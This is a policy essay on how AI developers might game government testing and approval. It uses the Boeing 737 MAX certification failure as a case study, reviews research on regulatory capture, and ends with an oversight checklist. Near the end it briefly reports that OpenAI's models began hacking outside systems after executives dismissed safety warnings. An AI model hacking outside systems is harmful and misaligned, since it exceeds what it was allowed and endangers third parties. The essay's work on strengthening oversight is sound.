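The easiest way to misuse official approval is to ask a question whose answer the developer already knows. Suppose Larkfield's own tests show that its model is useless for making biological weapons but very good at breaking into hospital networks. Larkfield asks a government laboratory to test for biological risk and gets an honest, reassuring report. Its board feels better about the release, though nobody has learned anything. An outsider can detect this by comparing the question with the developer's published list of risks. If the question omits the biggest risk on the list, the review was probably for show. The reviewer should therefore set the scope of the review, or at least add questions, and publish the questions with the answers.

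Leaving out bad results is harder to detect. Larkfield might try 20 attacks on its safeguards, see 6 succeed and report only the other 14. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about AI testing rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. But omissions may leave traces, such as gaps in the test numbering, a category missing since the last report, or a later reference to a failure that happened before the review. A reviewer can ask for a log in which staff enter every test before they run it, and can then repeat a random sample of those tests. A senior manager should sign a statement that the log is complete, and a deliberate omission should cancel any legal benefit that came with the review.

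A developer can also shop around for a lenient reviewer. Suppose three honest auditors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If Larkfield hires one of them, it has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it consults all three and publishes only the report it likes best, its chance rises to about 49%. The problem is worse because clients choose and pay their auditors. Warning signs include a change of auditor soon after a harsh report and a contract that ended early without explanation. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent such shopping. A simple term would require the developer to name every reviewer it had approached in the past two years and explain why any of them stopped.

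The same thing can happen with countries and states. If one government automatically accepts another's approval, developers will apply wherever approval is easiest. A government should accept another's approval only after checking that the test behind it covers the same risks and is at least as demanding as its own.

Some developers may treat silence as consent. Larkfield could send CAISI a 300-page file on Friday, release the model on Monday and announce that it had "briefed the government, which raised no objection". Outsiders should be suspicious of this claim unless it comes with a dated reply from CAISI. CAISI can prevent such claims by automatically replying that it has received the file but not reviewed it. Larkfield may be free to release the model if a deadline passes without an answer, but it is then acting on its own judgment and should say so.

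A developer can just as easily present a test as an endorsement, by naming the agency in an announcement but leaving out the version tested, the dates and the failures. To counter this, the agency can publish a short notice of what it did and did not test, and let developers use its name in advertising only with a link to that notice. If a developer overstates the result, the agency should correct the claim within a day or two, before customers rely on it.

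Sometimes nobody means to mislead anyone. Larkfield's executives assume that government testers would have objected to a dangerous release. The testers assume that Larkfield, which knows the model best, will decide whether their findings matter. An auditor checks that both kept good records. All of them have done their jobs, but nobody has judged whether the remaining risk to hospitals is acceptable. Adding another reviewer could make this worse, because everyone would have one more person to rely on.

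An outsider can check whether responsibility has disappeared in this way by asking each party to name who accepted the risk. If they name each other, nobody has accepted it. To fix this, one executive should sign the release decision and explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. Each reviewer should also give that executive a list of what they didn't check.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

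In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe two years earlier. The fullest account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, but they relied heavily on Boeing's internal documents.

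The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings. The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

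The FAA lets manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives checked whether designs met the FAA's requirements, and in this role they were supposed to represent the FAA. When Boeing surveyed them in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Four of these representatives knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA about the test.

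In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a "new function" would bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed. This plan resembles asking a narrow question, because the description affected how closely the FAA would examine MCAS. In 2015 another representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

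In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but in either case the FAA approved the removal without knowing how powerful MCAS had become.

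Much of this was within the rules. Boeing had no duty to share the 10-second result, and the committee accepts that the representatives sometimes broke no regulation by staying silent. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. But the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA could both say that the aircraft complied with the regulations, even though it was unsafe.

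The problems continued during the repairs. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react when MCAS fails. Those tests were part of the process for returning the MAX to service.

Congress changed the law in 2020. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a manufacturer that wants to modify a large aircraft must now list all known new systems and planned changes in one document at the start. FAA staff approve or reject each new company representative. Representatives can speak to the FAA at any time, and manufacturers must investigate and report any interference with them. Panels of specialists from outside the project also check whether the FAA staff working on it have missed a major issue.

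It is less clear how well the new system works. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation's inspector general doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify the next serious danger at Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations, but in 2024 an expert panel made 53 more, most of them to Boeing.

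The FAA has been more careful about returning Boeing's power to issue the final safety certificate for each finished MAX, which it took away in 2019. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks so the agency could compare Boeing's work with its own. After eight months of similar results, the FAA returned the power to Boeing for all MAX aircraft in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). This was a good test of Boeing's manufacturing checks, but it did not test the aircraft's design, which contained the fatal mistakes.

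### Where the comparison with AI fails

Boeing could not put the MAX into service without the FAA's certificate. CAISI can't refuse a certificate, so an AI developer can use CAISI's tests to seek protection without risking a formal refusal. An AI developer's safety staff don't act for the government as Boeing's representatives did. If they hide a bad result, they may mislead officials, but they are not misusing the officials' authority.

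Aircraft are also easier to judge than AI models. Engineers agree on much of what makes an aircraft safe, and investigators can usually recover flight data after a crash, but a hospital may never learn which model an attacker used. AI testers also have to consider people who try to defeat the safeguards, whereas nobody was trying to make MCAS fail. Regulators grounded the whole MAX fleet within days of the second crash, but nobody could withdraw a model whose weights are public.

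People study the MAX because it went badly. The FAA's safety record has historically been excellent, according to the inspector general's summary, so the two crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. The parallel with AI is strongest for changes made after a review. Boeing made MCAS more powerful without the relevant officials knowing, and Larkfield could similarly give its model a new tool after government testers had finished.

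### Pressures on officials

Officials may unintentionally help a company misuse their approval. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues that regulatory capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Officials who know they lack expertise often turn to the companies they are reviewing. To rely less on those companies, an agency can hire its own engineers and get second opinions from people the company doesn't pay.

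Keeping those engineers is difficult because AI companies want to hire them. Like auditors, officials who hope to work at Larkfield may be lenient towards it. But a long ban on moving to industry would make it harder for CAISI to recruit. A narrower rule would stop former officials from working on any model they had reviewed, and require current officials to withdraw from a review as soon as they discussed a job with the developer.

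Reversing a clearance is uncomfortable because it suggests that the clearance was a mistake. The FAA let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, and only after China, the EU and Canada had acted. The agency may have thought the evidence was too weak until then, so the delay doesn't prove that it was unwilling to admit a mistake. But an agency can reduce the temptation to defend a clearance by having officials who took no part in the original decision review it after a serious incident.

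Governments also want their own companies to beat foreign competitors. Boeing was under pressure to compete with Europe's Airbus, and FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. In a draft internal survey, 49% of the FAA employees who replied did not expect the agency to address safety concerns.

The US government promotes its AI companies as well. Its AI exports programme offers selected firms faster licence reviews, priority for federal credit and government help in selling abroad, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The Commerce Department still forced two Anthropic models offline in June, so promotion does not always override caution. But days later Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order, led talks at the G7 summit on expanding access to advanced AI. The official who decides whether a model is dangerous should not also be responsible for promoting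 its sale.

### Research on AI companies' influence

Companies can also influence the rules that officials apply. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes good rules that a company persuaded officials to adopt and bad rules that officials wrote without industry influence.

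Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what AI rules should achieve, showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy, and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers then independently classified the answers.

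| Type of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Relying on the prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

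Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would keep out competitors. Some also described how people move between government and industry. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The hire may have helped, but Microsoft might have got the second seat without it.

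These interviews help identify methods, but they can't show how often those methods work. The sample was small, the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place before the US government began restricting individual models. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead used news articles about major AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage also reveals attempts at influence more easily than it reveals their effects.

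Safety work can influence regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, distinguish technology that helps a firm avoid an existing law from technology that helps it influence future laws. As an example of avoidance, they describe a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard combined encrypted data to learn whether people who saw an online advertisement then bought the product in a shop. Google said the encryption stopped each side from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. Privacy laws usually apply only to such information, so encryption could also help a company argue that those laws didn't cover the deal.

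Their main example of influence over future laws is safety testing. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. They also describe the science of testing as too immature for detailed laws, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei did in 2024 when commenting on California's bill SB 1047. Together, these claims support the case for more research and voluntary standards over binding rules.

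Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests protect no one, and the science is immature, as UK AISI also says. Their evidence comes mostly from companies' statements, so it doesn't show that the argument changed any particular law. But it gives officials reason to ask developers why a test that is too unreliable to support a legal requirement is reliable enough to justify a release.

### Sacks's charge against Amodei

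David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, thinks some AI companies want regulation for their own benefit. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks argued that companies could slow down without Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He said they should get nothing in return for slowing down, and that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He has also called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

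The charge is plausible because many costs of regulation don't depend on a company's size. If audits, tests and lawyers cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $50 million one. Sacks made a similar point in October about Anthropic's draft bill, which would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

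A legislature could address much of this objection by changing the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, for example, counts revenue and spending on AI, so a small company would not fall under its audit rules just because computing had become cheaper. An agency could also raise a computing threshold every year.

Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, and one expert thought the idea made no sense when a training run cost billions of dollars. Another said that AI companies weren't trying to protect their markets because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses. That argument is much weaker now. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has since had two profitable quarters in a row and is beating OpenAI.

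Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. He expects a regulator to face pressure from many other groups, including teachers, doctors and lawyers, whose work AI threatens. If he is right, keeping AI companies away from the regulator would not be enough to protect it.

Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks of steering policy to benefit the industry while holding extensive AI investments. Those interests don't refute his argument, just as Anthropic's profits don't refute Amodei's. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the test is whether the plan would serve the public, and a rule can do that while also helping the company that proposed it.

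Sacks's own proposals have gaps. He is right that one company can slow down alone, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't stop its rivals. Product liability is a weak deterrent for a company that could cause far more harm than it can pay for.

Other critics worry more that companies will supervise themselves. Karpf accepts much of Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when the warning comes from the company winning the race. The White House accord of September 2026 gave these critics something specific to object to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

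On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the problem at OpenAI was that executives could ignore the warnings they received. The accord's outside auditors and board committees might help, but only if staff can reach them without going through the same executives.

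Sacks fears that large companies will write rules that burden small ones, while Karpf fears that the rules will place no burden on the large companies that write them. Both have reason to want someone outside the industry to set the standards, after a public process in which small companies and possible victims can object.

### A checklist for judging an arrangement

An official, journalist or board member can ask five questions about any arrangement for official advice, testing or legal protection.

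1. Has the developer disclosed everything relevant? The reviewer should have a signed log of all the tests, including the failures, and a list of every change to the model since they took place.
2. Has someone published the scope? The public should be able to see which version the reviewer examined, which questions they asked and what they left out, even if the detailed results are secret.
3. Who at the company made the decision? One named executive should accept the remaining risk in writing and stay accountable for it, even if the reviewer made a mistake.
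4. Can the reviewer say no? A reviewer without the power to block a release should at least be able to publish a negative finding without the developer's consent. It is worth asking when they last did so.
5. What would end the approval? The arrangement should list the changes and incidents that suspend it, and name someone outside the original review who checks for them.

Three failures matter more than others. If the developer has withheld results, nobody should rely on the review until the reviewer has seen them. If the reviewer can't withhold approval, the review may still uncover flaws that the developer can fix, but the developer shouldn't cite it as approval. If no executive will sign the decision, the agency should refuse to take part, because the developer may be hoping the agency will take the blame.
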